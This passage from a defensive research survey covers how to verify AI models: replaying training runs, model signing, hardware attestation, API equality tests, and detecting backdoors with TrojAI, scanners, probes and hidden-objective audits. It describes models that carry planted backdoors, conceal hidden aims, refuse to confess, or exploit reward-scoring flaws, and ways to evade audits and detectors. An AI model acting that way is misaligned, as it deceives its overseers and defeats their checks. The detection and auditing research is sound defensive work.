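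Honest updates alone did little to remove the backdoor, which still worked 99.5% of the time. Checking a random 10% of steps cut this to 7.2%. Each time a check caught a trainer, the system rejected the update and reduced that trainer's chance of getting another turn, so malicious trainers gradually lost influence. The checks were simulated, with an assumed detection rate of 90%. Seddik and colleagues took this rate from *PoTS* (2025), a method that looks for signs of a backdoor in individual training steps of a language model. Checking a step this way takes about a third as long as the step itself.

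The result depends on the attacker not knowing when training will end. An attacker who knew could poison the last few steps and leave no time for updates from honest trainers to undo the damage. An insider at a lab would probably know the schedule, and a lab doesn't normally have dozens of independent trainers taking turns. The experiment is more useful as a guide to which parts of a training run to check. A lab could replay all of the last part and a random sample of the rest, where a backdoor would have more time to fade.

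### Honest training on poisoned data

All these methods test whether the trainer followed the declared recipe. If the declared dataset contains a poisoned document, the verifier will train on the same document, get the same weights and approve the run. SciCheck caught wrong labels because they were not in the declared dataset. If they had been, the replay would have matched. Malicious training code also passes if the verifier runs the same copy, so the verifier should build its own copy from reviewed source code.

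A verified run still helps investigators because it rules out undeclared data in the parts that the verifier replayed and establishes which dataset they have to search. If a model later writes insecure code for one type of customer, they can look for training examples that might have taught it to. Banerjee and Aarne think this search is more manageable than finding all possible poison, because the number of catastrophic behaviours may be small. But nobody has shown that the search works reliably.

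Reinforcement learning creates another problem, because much of its data doesn't exist until the model produces it. Choi and colleagues' method doesn't apply there, since the trainer can't calculate a seed from future data. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* describes a fully repeatable system for reinforcement learning, which would at least let an auditor replay the training. If the model used websites or other outside tools during training, the lab would also have to save their responses, because they might change before the replay.

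### What remains unproven at the largest scale

These experiments were far smaller than the training of a leading model.

| Method | Largest model tested | Added cost | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion weights; 124 million in the main experiments | 1.3% of training, plus any replayed segments | The verifier can see the data, code and weights |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million weights | Training takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long; a full audit takes 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as normal training | At least one auditor is honest |
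| OVIG | 4 billion weights, about 25 million of them trained | 14.3% when replaying 5% of intervals, excluding the initial measurements | Most of the committee is honest, and the trainer cares about the deposit |
| SciCheck | 500,000 weights | 1.5 to 2.3 times the cost of retraining | The verifier is honest, and the trainer can't predict the checks |
| Backdoor absorption | ResNet-18 | 2.76% when checking 10% of steps | The attacker doesn't know when training ends |

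Srivastava and colleagues left training on many chips at once for later work, while Ai2 used up to 1,024 chips for Olmo 3. On a cluster of that size, machines fail and engineers restart the run, sometimes with possible changes to the data or settings. An auditor needs an accurate record of these failures, restarts and changes before a replay can match the original run. DeepSeek's system suggests that exact replays are possible at this scale, but DeepSeek presents it as an engineering tool and doesn't report using it to look for tampering.

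Replays may be affordable. Olmo 3 cost about $2.75 million, so repeating a tenth of the work would add roughly $275,000, and repeating all of it would double the cost. For a leading company, the delay and the use of scarce chips might matter more than the money.

It is less clear who should do the checking. An outside auditor would need access to the data, code and weights, which creates another opportunity for theft. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the audit on an isolated cluster that both the lab and the auditor trust. An internal team would avoid some of that risk, but an executive who ordered the tampering might also control the team.

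In principle, a cryptographic proof could show that a computation was correct without anyone having to trust the auditor. But one proof system took 22 minutes to prove a single training step on 16 images for a network with 10 million weights. Srivastava and colleagues' method took six seconds for a similar step.

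## How can a user check the model they download or call?

If a publisher signs its models, a user who downloads the weights can check that they match the signed files. A user who calls a model over the internet never receives the weights, so they have to rely on evidence from the provider's hardware or on statistical tests of the answers. These checks help establish which model the user is using, but they can't show that it is free of backdoors.

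### Signing and verifying a download

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a common format for signing models, developed through the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one signature can cover all of a model's files. These include the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads. An altered tokenizer could change a model's answers even if the weights were correct.

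To sign a model, the publisher runs a program that computes a hash of every file and lists the hashes in a manifest. The program signs the manifest with the publisher's secret key and saves the result in a separate file, without changing the model's files. The user downloads the model and the signature file, then runs a second program that uses the publisher's public key to confirm that the publisher signed the manifest. This program then hashes each downloaded file and rejects the model if any hash differs from the one in the manifest.

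The user must also know whose signature to expect, because anyone can sign a file with their own key. IBM tells users of its Granite models to check for a particular IBM email address and the IBM login service that verifies it. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes a check that uses a certificate, a file that ties a public key to its owner. Users download the certificate from the same NVIDIA service as the model and the signature, so an attacker who controlled that service could replace all three. Comparing the certificate with a copy saved earlier or obtained another way is safer.

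Publishers can sign a model without looking after a secret key by using Sigstore, a set of free signing tools and services. The publisher logs in through an identity provider, such as the company's login service, and receives a short-lived certificate. Sigstore's software signs the model with it, and a public log records the signature. Google recommends this as the default for models, since most developers would rather not manage keys or replace them after a theft.

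### Who signs models now?

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs every Granite 4.0 checkpoint on Hugging Face, though in its instructions it still describes signing as experimental and warns that changes may break existing set-ups. Google has tried out automatic signing on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated the format, but describes the work there as a prototype.

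In the Kaggle design, the site signs each model with the uploader's identity during upload, so authors don't have to do anything extra. But a thief with an author's login could upload an altered model and get a valid signature for it, unless the site asked for further proof of identity. This is a realistic risk, since Lanyado's search in 2023 found hundreds of exposed Hugging Face tokens with write permission.

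Users should also check who signed the model. NVIDIA's example of a model with its "Signed" badge is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature can prove that NVIDIA published that copy, but not that Meta released the same weights.

Users can check an unsigned model more simply with "hf cache verify", a command described in Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*. It compares the user's local files with the checksums (hashes) on the site and warns about missing or extra files. This will detect a damaged download or a change made on the user's own computer. But the checksums come from the same site as the files, so an intruder who could change both would escape notice. After the break-in of July 2026, Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models. Users could not have confirmed this by running the command, because they would have needed the publisher's signature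 or a hash they had recorded before the break-in.

### Records of how a model was made

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) briefly describes two standards that the software industry uses to record how software was made. SLSA is a set of rules for building software securely and proving it afterwards. It relies on in-toto, a format in which each party records the steps it carried out. With such records, a user could check that a model came from the company's official training system and from the code and data the company named.

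The other kind of record is a software bill of materials, a list of a program's components. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* explains that an AI version covers models, datasets, code, hardware, data processing and governance. Programs can read such a list, which makes it quick to find every model trained on a bad dataset. The usual "model card" on Hugging Face, by contrast, is a page of text written for people.

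These lists are weak evidence on their own. In a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, Sharif points out that the two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, describe a model's origins without any cryptographic check. A publisher can sign the list to stop others from changing it, but a signed list may still be wrong or incomplete, because an insider who secretly added training examples is very unlikely to list them.

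Most publishers don't state even basic facts such as which datasets a model was trained on or which model it was based on. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the labels on 1.92 million Hugging Face models and found that 7.1% of them listed training datasets and 29.6% listed a base model. These averages mostly describe models that few people use, since only 7.7% of the models had received even one "like", so popular models may be better documented. Maruseac and colleagues hope to add training data sources and hardware details to the OMS format, so that the signature covering the weights would cover them too.

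### Checking large models on GPUs

Ordinary verification programs compute hashes on a computer's main processor (CPU), which is slow for large models. Gan and Ghodsi found that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds. Their system, Sentry, hashes the weights on the GPU after they have loaded into its memory. It hashes many small blocks at once and combines the results into a single hash.

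Sentry's fastest version was 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU, depending on the model and the hash function. The largest gain was with SHA-3. With SHA-256, which is more common, the same GPU was at most about 30 times as fast, because modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256. Checking GPT2-XL, which takes up 8.6 gigabytes, needed only 54 megabytes of extra memory. GPT2-XL was the largest model tested, but it is tiny by current standards.

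*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that checking a 100-gigabyte model takes several minutes on a CPU and seconds on a GPU. The CPU figure may be too high, because the paper also estimates that a CPU would need 50 to 100 hours to check 10,000 models averaging 50 gigabytes, or 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes. A minute's wait matters little to someone who downloads one model, but a company that starts new copies of its models all day might skip a check that takes that long.

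Besides being faster, hashing the weights on the GPU leaves less opportunity to alter them after the check. Normally, a CPU checks the file and then sends the weights to the GPU, which runs the model. Someone with access to the GPU's memory, or to the connection between the two, could alter the weights after the check and before the model runs. Security specialists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use attack.

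A model can still change after it has been checked. Spoczynski and Melara's example code for loading a model reads the file once to hash it and again to load it, so the file could change between the two reads. An attacker could also change the weights while the model is running. Repeating the check, as another of Spoczynski and Melara's examples does every 30 seconds, would limit how long such a change went unnoticed. Gan and Ghodsi leave these later changes out of scope and assume that the user's own verification software is sound. If an intruder controls the computer that runs the check, the user can't rely on a message that verification succeeded.

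### Swapped weights, poisoned weights and a stolen key

Suppose a developer signs a sound model and uploads it, and an intruder at the download site then replaces the weights. The new file's hash doesn't match the one in the signed manifest, so verification fails. The intruder could write a new manifest to match, but couldn't sign it without the developer's key. They could also delete the signature, so users should refuse unsigned copies from a publisher that signs its models. Wiz found that outsiders could overwrite some Microsoft models, and signatures would have protected users who checked them.

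If the intruder had instead poisoned the training data six months earlier, the developer would have signed the backdoored model and verification would succeed. Signing earlier can help detect some changes made inside the company. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so its signature would also cover any alteration made while staff were optimising or packaging the model. Google recommends signing during training and checking the signature at each later step, which would catch an alteration made between steps.

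In the third case, a thief steals the developer's signing key, alters the weights and signs the result. Here too, verification succeeds, and it keeps succeeding until the developer discovers the theft and revokes the key, and the user's software receives notice of the revocation. A user who checks models against an old saved certificate may not find out for a long time. The developer also has to sign its genuine models again, or prove which signatures it made before the theft.

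Sigstore makes this attack harder because there is no long-lived key to steal. A thief could still take over the account that the developer signs with, but every signature appears in the public log, where the developer could notice one it didn't make. The log doesn't block signatures, so the fake model would pass verification until someone noticed the entry and warned users to reject it. A developer that uses Sigstore should therefore have a program that monitors the log for signatures made in the developer's name.

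### Attestation by protected hardware

A company that serves a model over the internet could publish a correct hash but run different weights. Attestation is meant to give remote users better evidence of which weights are running. It uses a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operator's software.

When the protected environment starts, the hardware hashes the software inside it. That software can then load the model and hash its weights. The hardware signs these hashes with a key that traces back to the chip maker. The user's program verifies the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved software and model. The user's connection must also end inside the protected environment, because otherwise the operator could show evidence from one machine and send answers from another.

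This removes the need to trust the provider's administrators, operating system and storage. In Spoczynski and Melara's design, users must still trust the processor, the GPU, the certificate authorities and the cryptography. They note that compromised firmware, imitation hardware and stolen attestation keys can be used to produce false evidence. The operator also has physical access to the machines, and chip makers' guarantees generally exclude physical attacks.

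The hashes are useful only if the user knows the correct values. Anyone can compute the correct hash for a model with public weights, but the developer has to supply it for a private model. The user then learns only that the provider is running the model the developer named, which is still useful if an independent auditor has tested a model with that hash. The evidence should also cover the system prompt, since someone at xAI changed Grok's behaviour by editing its system prompt and not its weights.

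Spoczynski and Melara listed hardware attestation as a future feature of their system because it depended on Intel technology that extends the processor's protection to the GPU. Users can't add attestation themselves, because the provider has to install suitable hardware and publish the evidence. Sharif proposes signing each answer to tie it to a version of the model and its training data, and notes that no production system does this.

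Cryptographic proofs could replace trust in the chip maker, but they have been far too slow. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) cites a 2022 method that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition network.

### Testing a model by its answers

Gao and colleagues also developed a test that needs no help from the provider. The user sends the same prompts to the provider's interface (API) and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of answers look like samples from the same model. The test has to compare whole sets because language models pick words partly at random, so identical models can give different answers to the same prompt.

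The test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. It averages this count over pairs of trusted answers, over pairs of API answers, and over mixed pairs. The score is the first average plus the second, minus twice the third. If all three averages are 12, for example, the score is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If mixed pairs match at only 9 positions, the score is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6, which suggests a different model. To see how large a score chance can produce, the researchers repeatedly compared the trusted model with itself, and set the limit so that an honest provider would fail 5% of the time.

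The main experiments used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and about 10 answers per prompt from each of the two models being compared. The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed models and models with a hidden watermark, but did much worse on the mildest compression. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, it detected every swap between unrelated models but only about three-quarters of swaps within the Llama family.

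After the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 examples of computer code, the test could detect the change more than half the time from the model's Wikipedia answers. This is encouraging for detecting tampering, because an attacker who plants a backdoor by fine-tuning might also disturb unrelated behaviour. But a careful attacker would design the training examples to leave ordinary answers unchanged, and the code examples weren't designed to do that.

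In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and found that 11 didn't match the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than $1. One service's answers differed from the original model's about as much as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Providers compress models to save money, which can change the answers, and so can a mistake in the settings that control randomness, so the results don't show that anyone had tampered with the 11 services.

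### How a provider could pass the test

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how dishonest providers can try to avoid detection. A provider can recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. It can also send only a fraction of all requests to the substitute. If that fraction is 1%, only two or three of 250 answers will come from the substitute, too few to shift the averages much.

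Even without such tricks, the test by Gao and colleagues detected compression in smaller models less than 20% of the time in these experiments, so the 77.4% median is a poor predictor of how well the test will work on any particular model. Two simpler methods were also unreliable. Programs trained to tell a compressed model's text from the original's were right about half the time, no better than guessing, and a model asked for its name may give a false one that the provider wrote into the system prompt.

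Cai and colleagues found that log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each token, are more reliable evidence than text alone. Not every API returns them. In March 2025, OpenAI's and DeepSeek's APIs returned them for the 20 most likely tokens, and Anthropic's returned none.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that asks the API for only one answer per prompt. As *DiFR* (2025) explains, the auditor typically generates 100 answers with a trusted copy of the model and ranks the API's answer against them using that copy's probabilities. If the two models are the same, high, middle and low ranks should be equally common over many prompts. Sending each prompt once may look less like an audit than sending it ten times. The test requires a copy whose probabilities the auditor can see, so in practice the model's weights usually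 have to be public.

Both tests check only whether the answers fit the expected pattern overall. A user with a trusted copy of the model could also try to reproduce each exact answer, allowing for small hardware differences, but only if the provider disclosed the random seed behind it. This would make it much harder to hide an occasional substitution.

All of these tests are poorly suited to finding a backdoor with a rare trigger. If one prompt in a million activated the backdoor, a test using 250 random prompts would have about a 0.025% chance of including such a prompt. Even then, a single odd answer would probably not change the test result. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A user who ran a test with a 5% false-positive rate every day would get about 18 false alarms a year from an honest provider, so a failed test is a reason to test again before accusing anyone.

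### Which checks can an ordinary user run today?

| Check | Can a user run it alone? | Cooperation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Compare files with a hub's checksums | Yes | The hub has to publish checksums |
| Verify a signature | Yes, for signed models | The publisher has to sign each release |
| Confirm how a model was made | No | The developer has to publish signed records |
| Test an API that serves public weights | Yes, with a trusted copy to compare | None for text; the provider has to supply log probabilities or seeds |
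| Test an API that serves private weights | Only for changes over time | The developer has to supply trusted answers or access |
| Attestation | No | The provider needs protected hardware, and the developer has to publish or confirm the expected hashes |

Users of private models have the hardest time checking them. They can save a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts and compare them with new answers each month, but a difference may only mean that the developer has updated the model. If the first answers came from a tampered model, the comparison won't reveal the tampering.

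With fairly little effort, developers could help users check a model by publishing signed answers to sample prompts for each version, generated on machines separate from the ones that serve customers. Users could then notice if an intruder had swapped the model only on the serving system. The developer would have to keep changing the prompts, because otherwise the intruder could prepare the right answers in advance.

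## Can examining a finished model reveal tampering?

Examining a finished model can reveal some backdoors, especially those that always produce the same response. In tests on language models with up to 14 billion weights, detectors have found most backdoors of this kind. Detectors do worse when a backdoor works only some of the time or produces varied output. No known method can certify that a large model is clean.

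There are two ways to examine a model. In what Banerjee and Aarne call black-box auditing, the examiner sends the model prompts and looks for suspicious answers. Anyone who can use the model can do this. In white-box auditing, the examiner looks at the model's weights or its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt). This requires a copy of the weights, so for a private model only the developer and any auditors it allows can do it.

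### TrojAI's blind tests

In 2020 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme to find backdoors, or "trojans", in finished models. Its premise was that a buyer receives a model from an outside supplier and can't see how it was trained. Research teams wrote the detectors, and NIST ran them on its own machines, without an internet connection, against models the teams had never seen.

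*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, counts 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny networks that recognise malicious PDF files to language models with up to 9 billion weights. Only 194, about 1%, were large language models.

The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis trains a second program to tell clean models from backdoored ones using statistics about their weights, such as the average and spread. It is fast because it does not run the model being checked. Trigger inversion starts from a possible misbehaviour and searches for a trigger that causes it. For an image classifier, a program starts with an arbitrary patch and keeps adjusting its pixels to push the model towards one wrong answer. If a small patch can do this on nearly every image, the model may have a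 backdoor.

The table gives the teams' scores as AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The weight-analysis column gives one team's scores in seven later rounds, and the trigger-inversion column gives the best score among three teams in each round.

| Kind of model | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
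|---|---|---|
| Image classification | – | 0.86–0.93 |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Text tasks such as sentiment classification | 0.95 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Agents in simple simulated worlds | 0.95–0.99 | 1.00 |
| Malware and network-attack detection | 0.72–0.99 | 0.71–0.99 |
| Large language models | – | 1.00 |

Weight analysis became less accurate as models grew, probably because larger models have more spare weights across which to spread a backdoor. Trigger inversion lost less accuracy but took far more computation.

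Triggers are harder to search for in text than in images, because a program can't change a word slightly the way it can a pixel. A program called BAIT avoids this problem by searching for the response instead of the trigger. If a model has learned one fixed response, the first word of that response makes the second very likely, even after an ordinary prompt. BAIT tries each entry in the model's vocabulary as a first word and checks whether a whole sequence follows with unusually high probability.

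BAIT had a perfect score on the language models, but the test set had only 12 of them, and their backdoors used fixed responses and worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators then took the four detectors that had perfect scores and tested them on models whose backdoors worked less often. Results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. In a similar experiment with smaller question-answering models, the typical score dropped by less than 0.05, so these weaker backdoors don't defeat every detector. But a backdoor that works only some of the time may be enough for an attacker who targets a widely used model.

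False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. Clean models can learn shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and attackers can exploit some of these shortcuts much as they would a planted trigger. A detector that flags one has found a real weakness, but the model hasn't been tampered with. Many detectors were also sensitive to details of training, such as the learning rate, so they might do worse on models from an unfamiliar developer.

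Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models "represent a security crisis" and that the models' size and the subtlety of new triggers make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Their tests don't fully support this conclusion, because they included no model above 9 billion weights. The perfect scores give some reason for optimism about detecting fixed responses, but very little about detecting triggers that consist of an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

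### Scanning for unknown triggers

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that doesn't need to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour in advance. It relies on three patterns that Microsoft found in backdoored models. First, the models tend to reproduce fragments of the data used to train in the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger. Second, when a prompt contains the trigger, the model concentrates on it almost independently of the other words, and the output becomes much less random. Third, part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. The scanner collects text that the model has memorised, picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by how strongly they show these signs.

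*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would still have about a 51% chance of flagging none of the 13.

The scanner also recovered a working trigger in most of six models backdoored to write insecure code. Microsoft acknowledges that such varied output is harder to deal with, which matters because an attacker is more likely to want insecure code than a fixed sentence. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers can't use it on a model they reach only through an API.

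A scan may show an investigator roughly where to look for a trigger without finding it or making the model misbehave. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a public model whose trigger was a word related to deployment. The method ranked prompts about deployment highest, but none of them set off the backdoor. For another model, with a trigger taken from *Romeo and Juliet*, it found prompts about playing an archaic character.

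### Simple probes on sleeper agents

In 2024, Anthropic researchers found early evidence that a model's activations could expose a backdoor. They tested a simple probe on the company's sleeper agents, the models whose planted backdoors had survived safety training. They recorded a model's activations on pairs of contrasting prompts, used the difference to define a direction, and scored new prompts by how far the activations lay in that direction. The probe detected when a model was about to misbehave with an AUC above 0.99, even when the contrasting prompts contained no hint of the trigger.

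The main objection is that the researchers planted these backdoors themselves, which may have left an unusually clear signal. A backdoor from a few poisoned web pages, or one designed to evade probes, might be harder to detect. TrojAI's evaluators found that detection depended heavily on how the backdoor was planted. They trained probes on 40 backdoored language models, using examples with the known triggers. The average best AUC was 0.998 when the harmful response had always come immediately after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later.

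*LLM Forensics* (2026) also separated prompts with known triggers from other prompts almost perfectly, in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. But some of the internal features that responded to the trigger did not control the backdoor behaviour, so switching off such a feature may not disable the backdoor.

All these probes work only on prompts that contain the trigger. An examiner who doesn't have the trigger has no such prompt to test, so probes are better suited to monitoring a model in use than to approving it beforehand.

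### Audits for hidden aims

A secret loyalty may have neither a fixed trigger nor a fixed response, so auditors need broader methods. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic asked four teams to examine a language model without telling them that it had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. Three teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. These teams had access to the weights and the training data, and their methods included analysing activations, searching the data and provoking the model with unusual prompts. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not find it. The result suggests that deeper access helps, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from differences in skill.

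Human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, and an audit succeeded if any guess was right.

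With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. White-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones. One altered the activations to make the model more honest, and success fell to 22.3%, partly because models then reported faults they didn't have. In other cases, a white-box tool produced a useful clue but the agent didn't follow it up, so a more capable agent might do better with the same tools.

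One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped the agent find this, but a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation did. The model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different AI companies. The agent then succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another. This is encouraging for detecting narrow loyalties that favour someone only under a private condition, although Lamerton and Roger's narrow loyalty got past black-box audits.

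Success also depended heavily on how the models had been trained. The agent's success rate across all the tools averaged 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the strongest training against confessing. An outside auditor wouldn't know which group a real case resembled. Every model tested had a planted behaviour, so these figures don't show how often the agent would accuse a clean model. Future models might also be better at hiding their behaviour than these were. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a model able to scheme could conceal its aims from evaluators.

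### The undetectability theorem

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors can't be detected by any practical test. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, which lets it change any application very slightly so that the model approves it. The bank can't tell that the model has this backdoor.

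One of their two main results applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, but only if the examiner can only test the model's outputs. The backdoored model checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature and changes its answer if it does. The proof assumes that nobody can forge a signature without the secret key, so an examiner who lacks the key has practically no chance of finding an input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers.

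The other result holds even if the examiner has all the weights and the training data. It covers two simple kinds of model: random Fourier features and random ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Both start from random numbers. The attacker trains the model correctly on the right data but secretly chooses starting numbers that contain a pattern. Detecting the pattern would mean solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. For random Fourier features, that problem is continuous learning with errors. For the networks, it is a version of finding a faint pattern in noisy data.

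The theorem proves that an attacker can build undetectable backdoors of these kinds, but it doesn't prove that every backdoor is undetectable. TrojAI's detectors and Microsoft's scanner found many backdoors that researchers had planted by more ordinary means. The white-box result also doesn't cover the large neural networks behind chatbots, though nobody has proved that those networks are safe from similar constructions.

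Both constructions require control over the model or the random numbers used to train it, which someone who only posts poisoned text on the web doesn't have. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning would probably leave detectable traces. The theorem is therefore more relevant to an insider, or to an intruder who can replace the weights. A lab could make the white-box attack harder by preventing whoever runs the training from choosing the random numbers, for instance by calculating them from the training data, as Choi and colleagues suggest.

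In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that attackers who work only through the labels of poisoned examples can't get this kind of protection. In such an attack, the model has to learn from the examples which inputs count as triggers. If it can learn this rule, a defender with equally many examples can learn it too by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the model can't learn it either, and the backdoor doesn't work. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, a defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked.

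But the defender needs labelled examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which the weights don't provide. An investigation after an attack might produce them. The proof is also about reconstructing the trigger rule, which is a different task from detecting that a model has a backdoor.

### How often would a warning be right?

Even a fairly accurate test gives mostly false alarms if tampering is rare. Suppose 1% of models have a backdoor, and a test catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Out of 10,000 models, the test would flag 90 of the 100 with a backdoor and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only about 15% of the 585 flagged models would have a backdoor.

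If half of the models had backdoors, as in TrojAI, about 95% of the same test's warnings would be right. A detector can therefore look much more useful on such a balanced set than it would be in practice, where tampering is presumably much rarer.

A second test can help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, about 77% of the models that failed both would have a backdoor. But the mistakes may well be related, because two detectors may both flag the same harmless shortcut as a trigger.

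A developer also can't simply remove the suspected backdoor after a warning. In one set of results from TrojAI's contest for repairing language models, the best entry scored 0.52 out of 1. The score is the share of the backdoor's success rate that the repair removed, multiplied by the share of general ability that the model kept. A warning is a good reason to look for a working trigger or a suspicious source of data before discarding a model that cost millions to train.

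### What a clean result leaves open

In the example above, a model that passes the test has about a 0.1% chance of having a backdoor, down from 1%. That is a useful improvement, but it depends on the test catching 90% of backdoors. If the test catches only 10% of the kind an attacker has used, the chance falls only to about 0.95%. For kinds of backdoor that no researcher has thought to plant, nobody knows what share of them the test would catch.

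An examiner cannot try every possible trigger. If a trigger were a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there would be a million billion sequences, and testing a million a second would take about 32 years. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the harmful behaviour, and if a single token worked, there would be only 100,000 to try. But a trigger can also be a topic or a situation. The examiner also has to recognise the harmful behaviour, which is difficult if it is a subtle bug in otherwise good code.

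If a scanner flags a string as a possible trigger, an examiner who has the training data can search it for that string. Finding a few hundred documents that pair the string with the same odd behaviour would be strong evidence of poisoning. The search is less useful if the poison looks like ordinary text, as in the Phantom Transfer experiments, and it will turn up nothing if the attacker edited or swapped the weights instead of poisoning the data.

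An earlier checkpoint lets the examiner focus on what has changed. Sheshadri and colleagues cite 2025 work by Minder and colleagues, in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. TrojAI's teams likewise found weight analysis most effective when they had clean reference models.

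Comparing a finished model with an earlier checkpoint fails to reveal a backdoor if both contain it. The comparison is also harder to interpret when a long stretch of training separates the two. A lab that keeps checkpoints from several stages can test each one for a suspicious behaviour, estimate when it first appeared, and search the data and access logs from that period.
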